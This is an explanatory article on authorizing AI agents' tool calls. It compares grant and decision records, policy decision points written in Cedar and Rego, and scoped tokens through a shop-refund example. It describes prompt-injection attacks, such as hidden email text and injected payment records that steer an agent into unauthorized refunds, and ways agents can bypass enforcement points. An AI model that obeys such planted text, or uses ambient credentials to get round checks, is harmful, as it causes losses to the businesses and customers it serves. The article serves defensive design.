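# Authorizing AI agents: stored authorization records, run-time policy decisions and scoped capability tokens compared

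## What does it take to authorize an agent's action?

In computer security, authorization determines who may do what, after authentication has established who is making the request. With ordinary software, the people who set permissions know roughly what a program will do, because a programmer wrote its steps. AI agents are harder to plan for. South defines an agent by its ability to act on decisions that a model makes while it is running (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body). The model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, so nobody can list the steps beforehand.

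Most of those steps are tool calls. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can ask for by name, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying out money. The model itself only produces text. A tool call is a piece of that text in an agreed format, with the tool's name and its arguments, and ordinary software then picks it up and runs it. A shop's support agent might produce this one:

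```json
{ "name": "issue_refund", "arguments": { "order": 1182, "amount_usd": 48 } }
```

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools and a client inside the agent's application calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, a fourfold rise within the year. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes MCP tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation. The designers also recommend that a human always be able to deny a call. Human approval works for an agent that makes five calls a day, but South expects it to become untenable as agents and their tools multiply, and a person clicking "yes" to the fortieth prompt of an afternoon provides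 little oversight anyway. Something other than a human has to decide most calls, and the model is the obvious candidate because it already has all the context.

### Why the model cannot authorize its own calls

But other people can write into that context. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a customer's email might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to refund a different order in full. The manager's instruction and the customer's email reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Developers can filter inputs and train models to resist, but Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AGENTCAP* that such defences are probabilistic and work inside the reasoning that the attacker is targeting. If the same model also granted permission, an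 attacker who controlled its choice of action could also make it authorize that action.

A second reason applies even when nobody is attacking. Windley (2026) argues in *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* that language models can explain policies and summarize rules, but that enforcement needs determinism, consistency and auditability, which a probabilistic system cannot provide. If a shop refuses a refund on Monday and allows an identical one on Tuesday under the same rules, those rules do not determine who gets a refund.

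When a misled model causes a real loss, the credential it runs with is usually the reason. Many agents run with a standing credential, such as a secret key to the payment service that stays valid for a whole session or longer. Every call uses that key, whatever prompted the call. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that the program can act without having to justify any particular request. An injection therefore doesn't have to defeat a check, because the payment service receives a valid key and pays. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) does not rule this out. Under it, authorization is optional, and servers that communicate with the client over a local process connection should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings that the program has from the moment it starts.

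*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler that collected usage statistics, and to let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it a licence to write anywhere in its home directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and let it overwrite the billing data.

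Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the permissions of the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one to use. Nobody had forged anything, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct. Patches made things worse, because the engineers added a system call for switching between the two authorities and then found that some applications needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

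An agent with a standing key is a confused deputy in this sense, because it acts on the manager's instruction and the customer's email with the same authority. It is also more vulnerable than the compiler, since Hardy's user could change one file name, whereas an injection can change which tool the agent picks and every argument it fills in. A capability is therefore not enough by itself if the agent properly holds several and an attacker can steer it to the wrong one. In Suresh and Gao's example, an injected transaction record directs a payment to the attacker. Paying is a permitted purpose and only the recipient is wrong, so their system also checks whether the recipient's details came from a trusted source.

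Their results are the best evidence here that moving the decision out of the model helps. They placed an authorization gate between agents and tools and tested it on two public collections of injection attacks, with 949 attacked tasks in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent. Attacks succeeded less often with the gate in every combination of model and benchmark, and with GPT-5.4 no attack succeeded on either benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run. The protection also depends on the policy written for the gate, since an overly permissive rule or a source wrongly marked as trusted lets the attack through.

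### The check outside the model

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives two principles for such a gate. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Least privilege requires every program to run with the smallest set of privileges it needs. A session-long payment key falls short of both, because the system checks only the key, and the key permits far more than the task needs. Remembering the results of earlier checks saves time, but Saltzer and Schroeder warn that the system must update every remembered result when authority changes, which matters a good deal for agents.

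Modern systems usually divide the checking between two components. In the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the policy decision point (PDP) computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and the policy enforcement point (PEP) enforces them when a request arrives. For an agent, the PEP sits in front of the tool and allows or blocks each call. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardized the messages between the two. The PEP sends a subject, an action, a resource and optionally some context such as the time, and the PDP returns true or false. Windley places a PEP before each tool call in the agent's loop and feeds a denial back to the model, which can then plan around it or ask a person. The PEP can only block calls that pass through it, so an agent that holds the payment key itself can bypass the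 check by calling the payment service directly.

OAuth is the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) names four parties. The resource owner can grant access, the client is the application that wants it, the resource server hosts what the client wants to access, and the authorization server issues access tokens. An access token is a credential with a stated scope and lifetime, which the client presents instead of the owner's password. When an MCP server uses OAuth, it acts as the resource server, the MCP client acts as the OAuth client, and every HTTP request must carry the token.

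OAuth differs in when it makes the authorization decision. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a token, and that the resource server then needs only to validate the token. Services therefore don't need to consult a central policy server on each call, but the access token becomes a remembered check of the kind that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. The token stays the same even if the owner's wishes or the policy change after it is issued.

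Hash functions and digital signatures make stored records and tokens trustworthy. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Even a small change to the data gives a different string, so comparing hashes exposes tampering. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that it hasn't changed.

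### One refund and three places to keep its permission

Suppose an online shop's support agent can read orders, answer customers and issue refunds. At 14:00 a manager asks the agent to refund order 1182, at most $50, before 18:00. The refund service behind the agent's tool can refund any order, for any amount, at any hour, so the permission has to be much narrower. Its scope is one action (a refund) on one resource (order 1182), with limits on an argument (an amount of at most $50) and on time (before 18:00). The scope also limits the permission to one use, which the manager did not mention but certainly meant.

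Many calls fall just outside the authorized scope. The agent might refund order 1128 after swapping two digits, or issue the refund at 18:20 because a queue was slow. It might pay $30 twice, with each payment under the limit, or attempt a $500 refund because of instructions injected through an email. But if a customer lies about a broken kettle and the agent refunds $48 on order 1182 at 15:00, the call is within scope and should pass every check. Authorization limits the damage a bad choice can do, but it does not prevent the agent from making one within scope.

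The shop can store this permission as a grant record. Before the agent acts, someone writes down what the manager approved in a form that nobody can alter afterwards, and the PEP checks for a matching entry before it allows a refund. A decision record preserves one allow or deny answer with the inputs that produced it. Both are types of authorization record.

The permission can instead come from current policy. The shop has rules, for example that support agents may refund up to $50 on an order with an open complaint, and a PDP applies them to each call. No separate object represents the manager's approval, unless the rules refer to one. Whether the agent may refund order 1182 at 15:00 depends on the rules and the shop's data at that time.

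The remaining option is to give the agent a capability token that carries the permission. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may have access to the object it names. The agent would present a signed token for a refund of order 1182, up to $50, until 18:00, and the PEP would check the token against the call. An ordinary access token may specify only "refunds", whereas a capability token lists the specific actions its holder may perform. A capability token also differs from an identifier, which should not grant access by itself. Knowing the billing file's name, for example, should not have been enough to overwrite it. Model Context Protocol designers similarly warn that when a tool returns a handle, such as a shopping basket number, an authenticated server should treat it as a name and check the caller's authorization on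 every call.

Designers of these systems disagree about how far each method can be relied on alone. Windley argues that delegation needs more than identities or tokens, because purpose and conditions may change between the grant and the action. Hardy wanted capabilities to be the foundation of the whole system, and reported that adding them to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Suresh and Gao, by contrast, combine all three methods in a single step, in which a policy engine makes the decision, issues a short-lived token and writes an audit record.

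### Four criteria for comparing them

Suppose that in March an auditor asks why $48 went out on order 1182 the previous autumn. A log line reading "allowed, 14:07" records the outcome, but the auditor can't use it to check the decision. The decision is reproducible if the auditor can rerun the evaluation with the recorded request, the policy then in force, the time of the decision and any other facts used, and get the same answer. Rerunning the evaluation in this way is called decision replay, and it does not send the money again.

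Security engineers also use "replay" for something they want to prevent. An agent sends a refund request, the connection times out, the agent tries again, and the customer receives two refunds totaling $96. An attacker might get the same effect by resending a captured request. Single-use tokens do not fully solve this, because the agent can obtain a second token from the same approval and use each one once. "Repeated use" covers every case in which one approval produces more effects than it allowed. Some papers call it semantic replay. A shop wants as much decision replay as possible and no repeated use, but a system can do well on one and fail badly on the other.

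The speed of withdrawal has a natural measure in the exposure window, the time between withdrawing a permission and the last moment at which it can still be used:

exposure window = last usable moment − moment of withdrawal

If the manager cancels the refund at 15:00 and the agent's token works until 15:05, the window is five minutes. If nothing checks for cancellations, the window is three hours, ending at 18:00. Comparisons should use the worst-case window, since an attacker will not keep to the average one. A window of zero also causes problems. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt someone using a file, while letting them finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive.

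To describe how narrow a permission is, let *N* be the set of calls the task needs and *P* the set the permission allows. Least privilege requires *P* to equal *N*. A misled agent can go beyond its task by making any call that is in *P* but not in *N*. With the standing key, these include calls on every other order in the shop. To enforce a limit on uses, some component also has to count them, because a refund call doesn't show whether it is the first or the second.

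Finally, the shop must build and run the stores, policies, signing keys and services, have people maintain them, and accept the delay they add to each call. It must also decide what happens when a part breaks. To fail closed is to deny the action whenever any part of the authorization system is unavailable or in doubt. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly, while one that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed. But if the PDP is down from 17:30 to 18:10, order 1182 gets no refund that day, and someone has to explain that to the customer.

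## How does a stored authorization record control an agent?

A stored authorization record controls an agent only when a component that the agent cannot bypass refuses to proceed without it. Suppose the manager's approval for order 1182 is in a database by 14:02, with the $50 limit and the 18:00 deadline. If the agent still holds the standing payment key, it can refund any other order at 14:03, and the record will only help whoever investigates afterwards.

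The policy enforcement point (PEP) in front of the refund tool can enforce the stored authorization record by blocking every call that no valid record covers. Alternatively, an authorization server can look up the record when the agent asks for a token and withhold the token if the record is missing or no longer valid.

McGuinness (2026) argues in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* that a consent record proves someone approved something but does not govern the work that follows. McGuinness makes a similar point about the tickets that many teams use for approvals. A ticket records who should do what, but it doesn't limit an agent's access, and closing it doesn't revoke any access.

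A grant record exists before the agent proposes any call, so a PEP or an authorization server can require it. The same record may cover many calls or none. Most decision records are log entries that the system writes after answering a call, so they cannot affect that call. A decision record can control a call if the system writes it before answering and creates the agent's credential from it.

### From a request to a conditional token

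McGuinness calls a grant record a Mission. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth. It dates from July 2026, is still at its first version and expires in January 2027. It is an individual draft, which means it is McGuinness's own proposal and not the agreed work of an IETF group, so a shop that built on it today would be relying on an unsettled design. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) is a separate individual draft with approved missions and a mission log, designed as a new protocol instead of an extension to OAuth.

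In McGuinness's draft, the agent starts by submitting a Mission Intent, a structured description of the task. It must contain a goal in plain words, the resources involved and an expiry time, and it may also propose the specific authority the agent wants. The agent sends it directly to the authorization server, because a request that passes through the user's browser is easier to tamper with. The server treats the Intent as untrusted, which is sensible because the agent may already have read a malicious email. It also rejects any top-level field that the draft does not define, so an agent cannot, for example, include a ready-made hash.

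The server derives an Authority Set from the Intent. Each entry in the set specifies a resource, the permitted actions and any constraints. The goal alone grants no permissions. If the agent proposes a refund of up to $80 and the shop's policy caps refunds at $50, the server narrows the entry to $50. When a server works by narrowing, the same Intent and policy version must produce the same Authority Set. McGuinness also permits servers to generate the entries from free text, even with a model's help, but the result may then vary between runs. This brings back some of the unpredictability that the outside check was meant to remove, although a person still has to approve the result.

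The server then authenticates the manager and shows the derived entries. The draft does not allow the server to show only the goal, because the entries may not match it. If the agent swapped two digits and asked for order 1128, the manager has a chance to notice. The screen must also set the server's entries apart from any text the agent supplied, so that an agent cannot write a goal that looks like an approved entry.

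When the manager approves, the server computes two hashes. The intent_hash covers the approved Intent, and the authority_hash covers the approved Authority Set. The calculation is the same for both:

authority_hash = SHA-256(canonical form of {type, issuer, Authority Set})

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The canonical form puts the fields in a fixed order so that JSON texts differing only in field order have the same hash. Including the type prevents anyone from passing off a hashed Intent as a hashed Authority Set, and including the issuer, the server's address, prevents anyone from moving an approved object to another server. McGuinness keeps the two hashes separate because a token may carry the authority to a service that never receives the task description.

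The server then stores the Mission. For the refund, it would look roughly like this, without a few of the required fields and with the hashes cut short:

```json
{
  "id": "msn_7Kq2vX9bT4mR1zL8nP5cW3yD",
  "state": "active",
  "intent": {
    "goal": "Refund order 1182, at most $50, before 18:00",
    "resources": ["https://refunds.shop.example/orders/1182"],
    "expires_at": "2026-10-15T18:00:00Z"
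  },
  "authority_set": [{
    "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://refunds.shop.example/orders/1182",
    "actions": ["refund.issue"],
    "constraints": {
      "max_amount": { "amount": "50.00", "currency": "USD" }
    }
  }],
  "intent_hash": "sha-256:wQ7p...",
  "authority_hash": "sha-256:l3Kv...",
  "approver": { "iss": "https://login.shop.example", "sub": "manager-04" },
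  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "policy_version": "refund-policy:v17",
  "created_at": "2026-10-15T14:02:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-15T18:00:00Z"
}
```

Every field except the state is now fixed. The record has no field that limits the agent to one refund, because the draft defines a cap on how many times the server issues tokens but not on how many refunds the agent makes with them.

The server enforces the Mission when the agent asks for a token at 14:05. It finds the Mission through the one-time code that the approval produced. It does not accept a Mission identifier from the agent as grounds for a token, so an attacker cannot get a token just by knowing an identifier. The server issues a token only if the Mission's state is exactly "active" and refuses for any other value, including one it does not recognize. It must check the state and issue the token in one indivisible step, so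 that a cancellation cannot happen between the two.

The token contains the approved entries or a narrower version of them, along with the Mission's identifier and authority_hash. In McGuinness's example, it lasts 300 seconds. No token may outlast its Mission, so a token issued at 17:58 for a Mission ending at 18:00 would stop working at 18:00. Revoking the Mission prevents new tokens from being issued, but existing tokens work until they expire unless the refund service checks the Mission's state with the authorization server.

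The refund service can enforce the entries from the token alone. It must refuse the call if it finds a constraint it cannot interpret or enforce. Some older services read only an OAuth scope such as "refunds", not the $50 limit, so a shop that depends on the limit must send its refunds through a service that enforces it. If the refund service also accepts tokens with no link to a Mission, a token with the same entries would keep working even after the manager cancelled the Mission. McGuinness calls this "downgrade by omission", and the design lets services reject every token that lacks a Mission.

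The hashes make tampering with the stored record harder to hide. If someone with access to the database changes 50.00 to 500.00, the Authority Set no longer matches its authority_hash. If they also replace that hash, it no longer matches the one in tokens the server signed earlier. But the hashes cover only what the server recorded. McGuinness acknowledges that they do not prove that the manager understood the request or that the screen displayed it accurately. A faulty or malicious screen could show a $50 limit while the server records $500, and both hashes would still be valid.

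### What an active Mission leaves unchecked

McGuinness's draft governs which tokens an agent can get and leaves the evaluation of individual actions to a separate layer. The refund service can compare a call with the limits in the token, but nobody checks whether the refund is still right at the moment of the call. If the customer's bank reverses the original payment at 14:30, the Mission stays active and the token stays valid, so the customer may get the money twice. The draft also does not require evidence for each consequential action or tie the permission to a particular tool's identity.

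McGuinness accepts that an active Mission can become, within its limits, the same ambient authority that made the standing key dangerous. The potential for harm is small when a Mission covers one order and $50, but much larger when it covers the day's refund queue, because nobody can list those orders in advance. For such tasks, McGuinness recommends constraints that hold for every object the agent might touch, such as one customer or a maximum amount, and a separate Mission for each task instead of one broad Mission for the agent's whole lifetime.

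Prompt injection remains possible inside those limits. Injected text cannot expand a Mission's authority, because the server fixed that authority when the manager approved the Mission. But if a Mission allows the agent to read customer records and send email, its entries cannot express a rule against emailing those records.

McGuinness's *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* describes the layer that would check individual actions. Each consequential decision would require the Mission as an input, but the resource's current policy would determine the answer, so an agent with an active Mission could still be denied. The layer would also keep records of its decisions as evidence, alongside the grant record. The tool would verify a hash of the call's parameters just before running it, so that an agent couldn't get approval to send $48 and then send $480.

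### Deriving authority from a decision record

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) makes the decision record the source of the agent's authority. Under its Distributed Trust Framework, published in May 2026, an agent's identity gives it no authority to make high-stakes changes. The agent proposes an action, and the system writes up the case for it in a Justification Proof before anyone decides. This object is closer to a completed application form than to a mathematical proof. Its five fields do not include the agent's own reasoning.

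| Field | Contents | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent wants to change | Refund $48 on order 1182 |
| Context | The facts available for the decision | The manager's grant, the order total, no earlier refund |
| Policy basis | The rules that apply, with their versions | Refund policy, version 17 |
| Risk | The risk class and the approval it requires | Low |
| Boundary | The most that an approval can permit | This refund only, until 15:05, after a fresh check for earlier refunds |

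Several evaluators then examine the same proof independently. He and Yu's prototype has seven, which cover policy, the state of related systems, risk, simulated effects and referral to a human. Each one approves, rejects or abstains, and a fixed rule combines their answers using a threshold of *k* approvals and a threshold of *r* rejections:

- Reject if an evaluator with a veto rejects, or if at least *r* evaluators reject.
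- Approve if at least *k* evaluators approve, fewer than *r* reject and nobody uses a veto.
- Escalate in all other cases.

Low-risk actions in the prototype need three approvals from at least two classes of evaluator. If *r* is two, an action passes with four approvals, one rejection and two abstentions. Two approvals and five abstentions lead to escalation.

He and Yu use several evaluators because they fail in different ways. A policy checker may apply the right rule to stale facts, while a simulator may handle the ordinary case well but have no information about a protected account. Using several helps only if they are independent. If all seven read the same outdated order database, they can all approve a refund that the customer has already received. He and Yu acknowledge that such a group gives less protection than one would expect from its size.

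After an approval, a component called the broker creates an Execution Identity, a short-lived credential for the approved action. The broker can make the credential narrower than the proof's boundary but never broader. It checks the actual call against the credential before allowing it. In the prototype, credentials for destructive actions had a median lifetime of five minutes. An Evidence Chain records the proposal, context, policy, proof, evaluators' answers, voting rules, decision, credential, attempted action and outcome.

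The framework has four invariants, meaning conditions that must hold for every action it governs:

1. No high-stakes action executes without a valid Justification Proof.
2. The system issues no Execution Identity unless the combined decision is to approve.
3. An Execution Identity never permits more than the proof's boundary.
4. Every proposal has exactly one complete Evidence Chain, even if the system rejects the proposal.

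These conditions follow from the order of the steps, as long as every component works correctly. He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised the verification layer, which includes the evaluators, the broker and the evidence store, and that no governed action can bypass it. An attacker who controls the broker could issue credentials without proof. So the shop no longer has to trust the agent, but it has to trust and secure a fairly large system. McGuinness's draft likewise depends on an honest authorization server.

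He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic cloud operations, such as shutting down servers and changing live settings. Of these, 2,400 were unsafe or adversarial. The full system blocked or escalated all 2,400, while a policy check in front of standing credentials let 336 through. The average decision took 58 milliseconds.

He and Yu also removed components one at a time. In 300 cases, they changed the action, the resource or the time after approval, and the full system refused all 300. When they removed the Execution Identity, all 300 became executable despite the intact decision records, because the cloud platform still accepted the agent's broad standing credential. The perfect scores call for some caution because He and Yu chose both the failures and the defences, and a real attacker would look for cases they had not thought of.

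The timing of storage also matters for a refund. He and Yu regard an execution as incomplete until the system has stored its evidence, and they treat missing evidence as a failure of authorization. But a failed database write doesn't reverse a payment that has already reached the customer's bank. To control the payment, the system must store the proof and the approval before the broker releases the credential, and only the outcome can be stored later. The prototype's evidence store suits this order because it adds about four entries per proposal, for the proof, the evaluators' answers, the credential or refusal, and the outcome.

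### Detecting changes to stored records

An append-only store accepts new entries but offers no operation for changing or deleting old ones. Someone with direct access to the disks may still be able to change or delete them, so a system can also chain its entries with hashes. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so its own hash depends on every earlier entry. Hash chaining is one of several suitable techniques that He and Yu list.

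Nobody can work out SHA-256 in their head, but a toy function shows the principle:

hash = (7 × previous hash + 3 × amount) mod 101

Here "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101, and the first entry uses 0 as its previous hash. A short chain for the refund looks like this:

| Entry | Event | Amount | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves a refund on order 1182, up to the amount shown | 50 | 0 | 49 |
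| 2 | PEP allows a refund | 48 | 49 | 83 |
| 3 | Shop closes the grant | 0 | 83 | 76 |

Suppose someone later changes the limit in entry 1 from $50 to $500. The hash of entry 1 becomes 86, but entry 2 still contains 49, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. A careful attacker would also recompute entries 2 and 3, whose hashes become 39 and 71. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who kept the old final hash of 76 can detect the change. The shop therefore needs to send its latest hash regularly to someone outside the attacker's reach, such as an auditor.

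The toy function gives a hash of 49 for both $50 and $151, so an attacker could replace a $50 limit with $151 without changing any hash. A real hash function must not have this weakness. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute with SHA-256, and the hash covers the full text of the entry, not just one number.

A valid chain does not prove that its entries were true when they were written. If a faulty program records at 14:02 that the manager approved $500, the chain preserves the mistake. A valid chain can also be missing entries. If an employee pays a refund directly with the payment key and nobody records it, entries 1 to 3 still form a valid chain. If someone deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries are also a valid chain, and the deletion can be detected only if somebody outside the system holds the hash of entry 3.

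To find omissions, the shop has to compare its chain with a list from another source, such as the payment processor's statement of refunds. He and Yu similarly match their evidence against Amazon's own log of calls to its cloud services.

### Can an unalterable record hold a changing permission?

The manager can revoke a grant even though the record of it cannot be altered. If the manager cancels the refund at 15:00, the shop can append a new entry recording that the manager revoked the grant at that time. The PEP or the authorization server then reads all the entries for the grant, and the most recent change of status determines whether it is active. The original entry, "approved until 18:00", stays unchanged and remains a correct account of what the manager approved at 14:02.

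In McGuinness's draft, the state is instead a field that the server updates while everything else stays fixed. A single field is quick to read, but unless the server logs changes elsewhere, overwriting it loses the time of the change and the name of the person who made it, which appended entries keep. Under the draft, "revoked" and "expired" are final, so a manager who reconsiders at 15:10 has to approve a new Mission. Raising the limit to $80 also requires a new approval, because the existing authority_hash covers the $50 limit.

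Appending works only if the component that checks the record reads the newest entry. A PEP that relies on a copy from 14:55 will still find an active grant at 15:01, so the exposure window has to include that delay. The objection is harder to answer when nobody records a change as a change of permission. The customer may withdraw the complaint, or the fraud team may flag the account, without anyone remembering that a grant for order 1182 is still open. The shop can write rules that revoke grants after such events, but it has to anticipate them. Otherwise, something has to check the current facts when the agent makes the call.

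### Payment mandates

Payment companies are developing a version of the grant record that the agent carries with it. According to PayPal, today's payment systems tie authorization to a person's presence at the checkout, which does not work when an agent shops alone. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which came from Google, uses signed digital objects called mandates as evidence of what the person wanted.

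IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes the protocol as Google launched it, with more than 60 partner companies including American Express and PayPal. In that version, an intent mandate held the shopper's instructions, and a cart mandate held the exact item and price. The current design has a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the payment, and each has an open and a closed stage.

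For example, a shopper might tell an agent to buy a new kettle for at most $50 before 18:00. A Trusted Surface, a screen that the parties trust to obtain informed consent, shows the shopper these terms. The shopper then signs the open mandates, which contain the terms and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a kettle for $48, it signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key. According to Eco, a vendor that has summarized the specification, the agent presents both the open and closed mandates, and the verifying parties check the closed mandate against every constraint in the open one.

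That comparison allows the mandate to stop a purchase as well as serve as evidence. The agent's signature alone offers little protection, because a misled agent will sign for a $500 kettle as readily as for a $48 one. The shopper's signed limit gives the merchant a reason to refuse a purchase that exceeds it. Under AP2, the merchant is responsible for verifying that the agent has approval to buy those items, and the payment processor is responsible for verifying that the payment credential covers that checkout. If they skip these checks, the signed mandates won't stop an unauthorized purchase.

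The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry these mandates through a checkout, adds a signature from the business. The checkout mandate must contain the full checkout terms and the business's authorization, so the mandate's signature also covers the business's earlier one. Neither side can then change the price without invalidating a signature.

Google executives quoted by IBM call the result a "non-repudiable audit trail", meaning that a signer cannot credibly deny having signed. That description is reasonable, but the signatures have the same limit as McGuinness's hashes. A signature shows that someone used a key to sign certain terms. Whether the shopper understood those terms depends on the Trusted Surface.

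AP2 has more commercial backing than track record so far. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body known for passkeys, along with Verifiable Intent, a related standard that Google developed with Mastercard for logging the agent actions that users authorized. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 still has a pre-release number and that open standards for agent shopping are at an early stage. That version added purchases with no human present, which depend most on the mandate.

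Carrying the record also makes it harder for the shopper to cancel. A shop with a central store can append a revocation and check it on the next call, but a merchant who sees only a signed mandate cannot tell that the shopper has cancelled, because the signature is still valid. According to Eco, the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

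## How does a policy decision point answer an agent's request?

A policy decision point (PDP) can check current facts on every call, so it can refuse the refund on order 1182 once the customer's bank has reversed the payment, even though the manager's grant record is still active. This works only if someone writes the rules in advance and supplies the right facts each time.

### Turning a tool call into a request

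The agent proposes a refund of $48 on order 1182. The policy enforcement point (PEP) holds the call and sends a request to the PDP. The two can communicate through the Authorization API from AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's working group on authorization. The foundation's members approved it as a final specification in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). A final specification is not subject to further revision, so the shop can rely on this format, but it can't yet rely on McGuinness's Mission draft in the same way.

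For the refund, the request might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "manager-04" },
  "action": { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "1182" },
  "context": {
    "agent": "support-agent",
    "task": "case-311",
    "amount_usd": 48,
    "time": "2026-10-15T15:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

Gazitt and colleagues do not specify how a PEP should extract these values from a tool call. AuthZEN is developing COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN") to do this for MCP tools. Under COAZ, a tool's definition can include a mapping, a set of short expressions that the PEP uses to place arguments and token fields in the correct parts of the request. In July, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) announced in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* that the work now consists of a general framework and a separate binding for MCP. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group*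 page lists both as drafts.

*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, an earlier draft from February by Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), describes the steps in detail. The human user is the subject and the agent appears in the context, so a policy can evaluate each separately. At least one field of the subject must come from the access token, which the PEP must validate first. The model writes the tool's arguments but can't alter a signed token. In the request above, the PEP would therefore take the manager, the agent and the task from the token, the order and amount from the arguments, and the time from its own clock. If the mapping refers to an argument missing from the call, the PEP must not run the tool.

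The PDP usually needs more facts than the request contains. Gazitt and colleagues note that many PDPs store no data and rely on the PEP to send everything, while others look facts up. The shop's PDP reads order 1182 from the order database, so its answer can only be as current as that data. It finds that the manager approved a refund of up to $50 for case-311, with a deadline of 18:00, and that the flags `refunded` and `payment_reversed` are both false.

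### Evaluating the rules

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The shop could write its refund rules in Cedar as one permission and one prohibition:

```cedar
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  context.agent == "support-agent" &&
  context.task == resource.refund_task &&
  context.amount_usd <= resource.refund_limit_usd &&
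  context.time < resource.refund_deadline
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  resource.refunded || resource.payment_reversed
};
```

Cedar calls the subject the "principal". The lines in round brackets select the requests that a policy applies to, and the `when` block adds conditions. The PDP converts both times to seconds since a fixed date so that Cedar can compare them as numbers. The policies don't refer to order 1182, and the manager's approval is in the order's data, so the same two policies work for every order in the shop.

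As Cedar's documentation explains, the engine evaluates every policy separately, and each one comes out as true, false or an error. It then combines the results:

1. If any `forbid` policy is true, the answer is Deny.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` policy is true, the answer is Allow.
3. Otherwise, the answer is Deny.

For the call at 15:00, the agent and the task match, 48 is at most 50, and 15:00 is before 18:00, so the `permit` policy is true. Both flags are false, so the `forbid` policy is false. The PDP allows the refund because one permission applies and no prohibition does.

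Now suppose that the bank had reversed the payment at 14:30. The agent makes exactly the same call with the same token, and the `permit` policy is still true. But `payment_reversed` is now true as well, which makes the `forbid` policy true, and the first rule settles the matter before the permission counts. The other calls from the running example come out like this:

| Call | `permit` | `forbid` | Answer |
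|---|---|---|---|
| $48 on order 1182 at 15:00 | true | false | Allow |
| The same, after the bank reverses the payment | true | true | Deny |
| $500 on order 1182 at 15:00 | false | false | Deny |
| $48 on order 1182 at 18:20 | false | false | Deny |
| $48 on order 1128 at 15:00 | error | false | Deny |

Nobody approved a refund on order 1128, so the order has no `refund_task` for the `permit` policy to read, and the policy ends in an error. Cedar skips policies that end in errors. This is harmless here, because skipping the only `permit` policy leaves the default answer of Deny.

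Skipping a prohibition is more dangerous. If a developer renames `payment_reversed` in the database and forgets to update the policy, the `forbid` policy fails with an error on order 1182, Cedar skips it, and the shop pays the customer twice. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that produces an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty policy to a hundred working ones could make an application refuse everything. The engine reports which policies failed, so the application can choose to be stricter. For payments it probably should be, since a refused refund is easier to correct than a double one.

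Rego, the language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent, leaves more to the author. A Rego policy denies by default only if someone writes that default, and a prohibition overrides a permission only if the rule for allowing includes it:

```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  within_approval
  not prohibited
}
```

The missing-field problem also exists in Rego. A rule that reads a missing field has no result, so `prohibited` doesn't hold, `not prohibited` succeeds, and the refund goes through.

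### Enforcing the answer

For the allowed refund, the PDP's whole reply can be `{"decision": true}`. For the denied one, it can add reasons:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason_admin": "Forbidden: payment_reversed is true",
    "reason_user": "This order cannot be refunded."
  }
}
```

The PDP sends this denial with HTTP status code 200, which indicates success, because it evaluated the request without error. Error codes indicate a problem with the request itself. A PEP that treats every 200 as permission would let every denied refund through.

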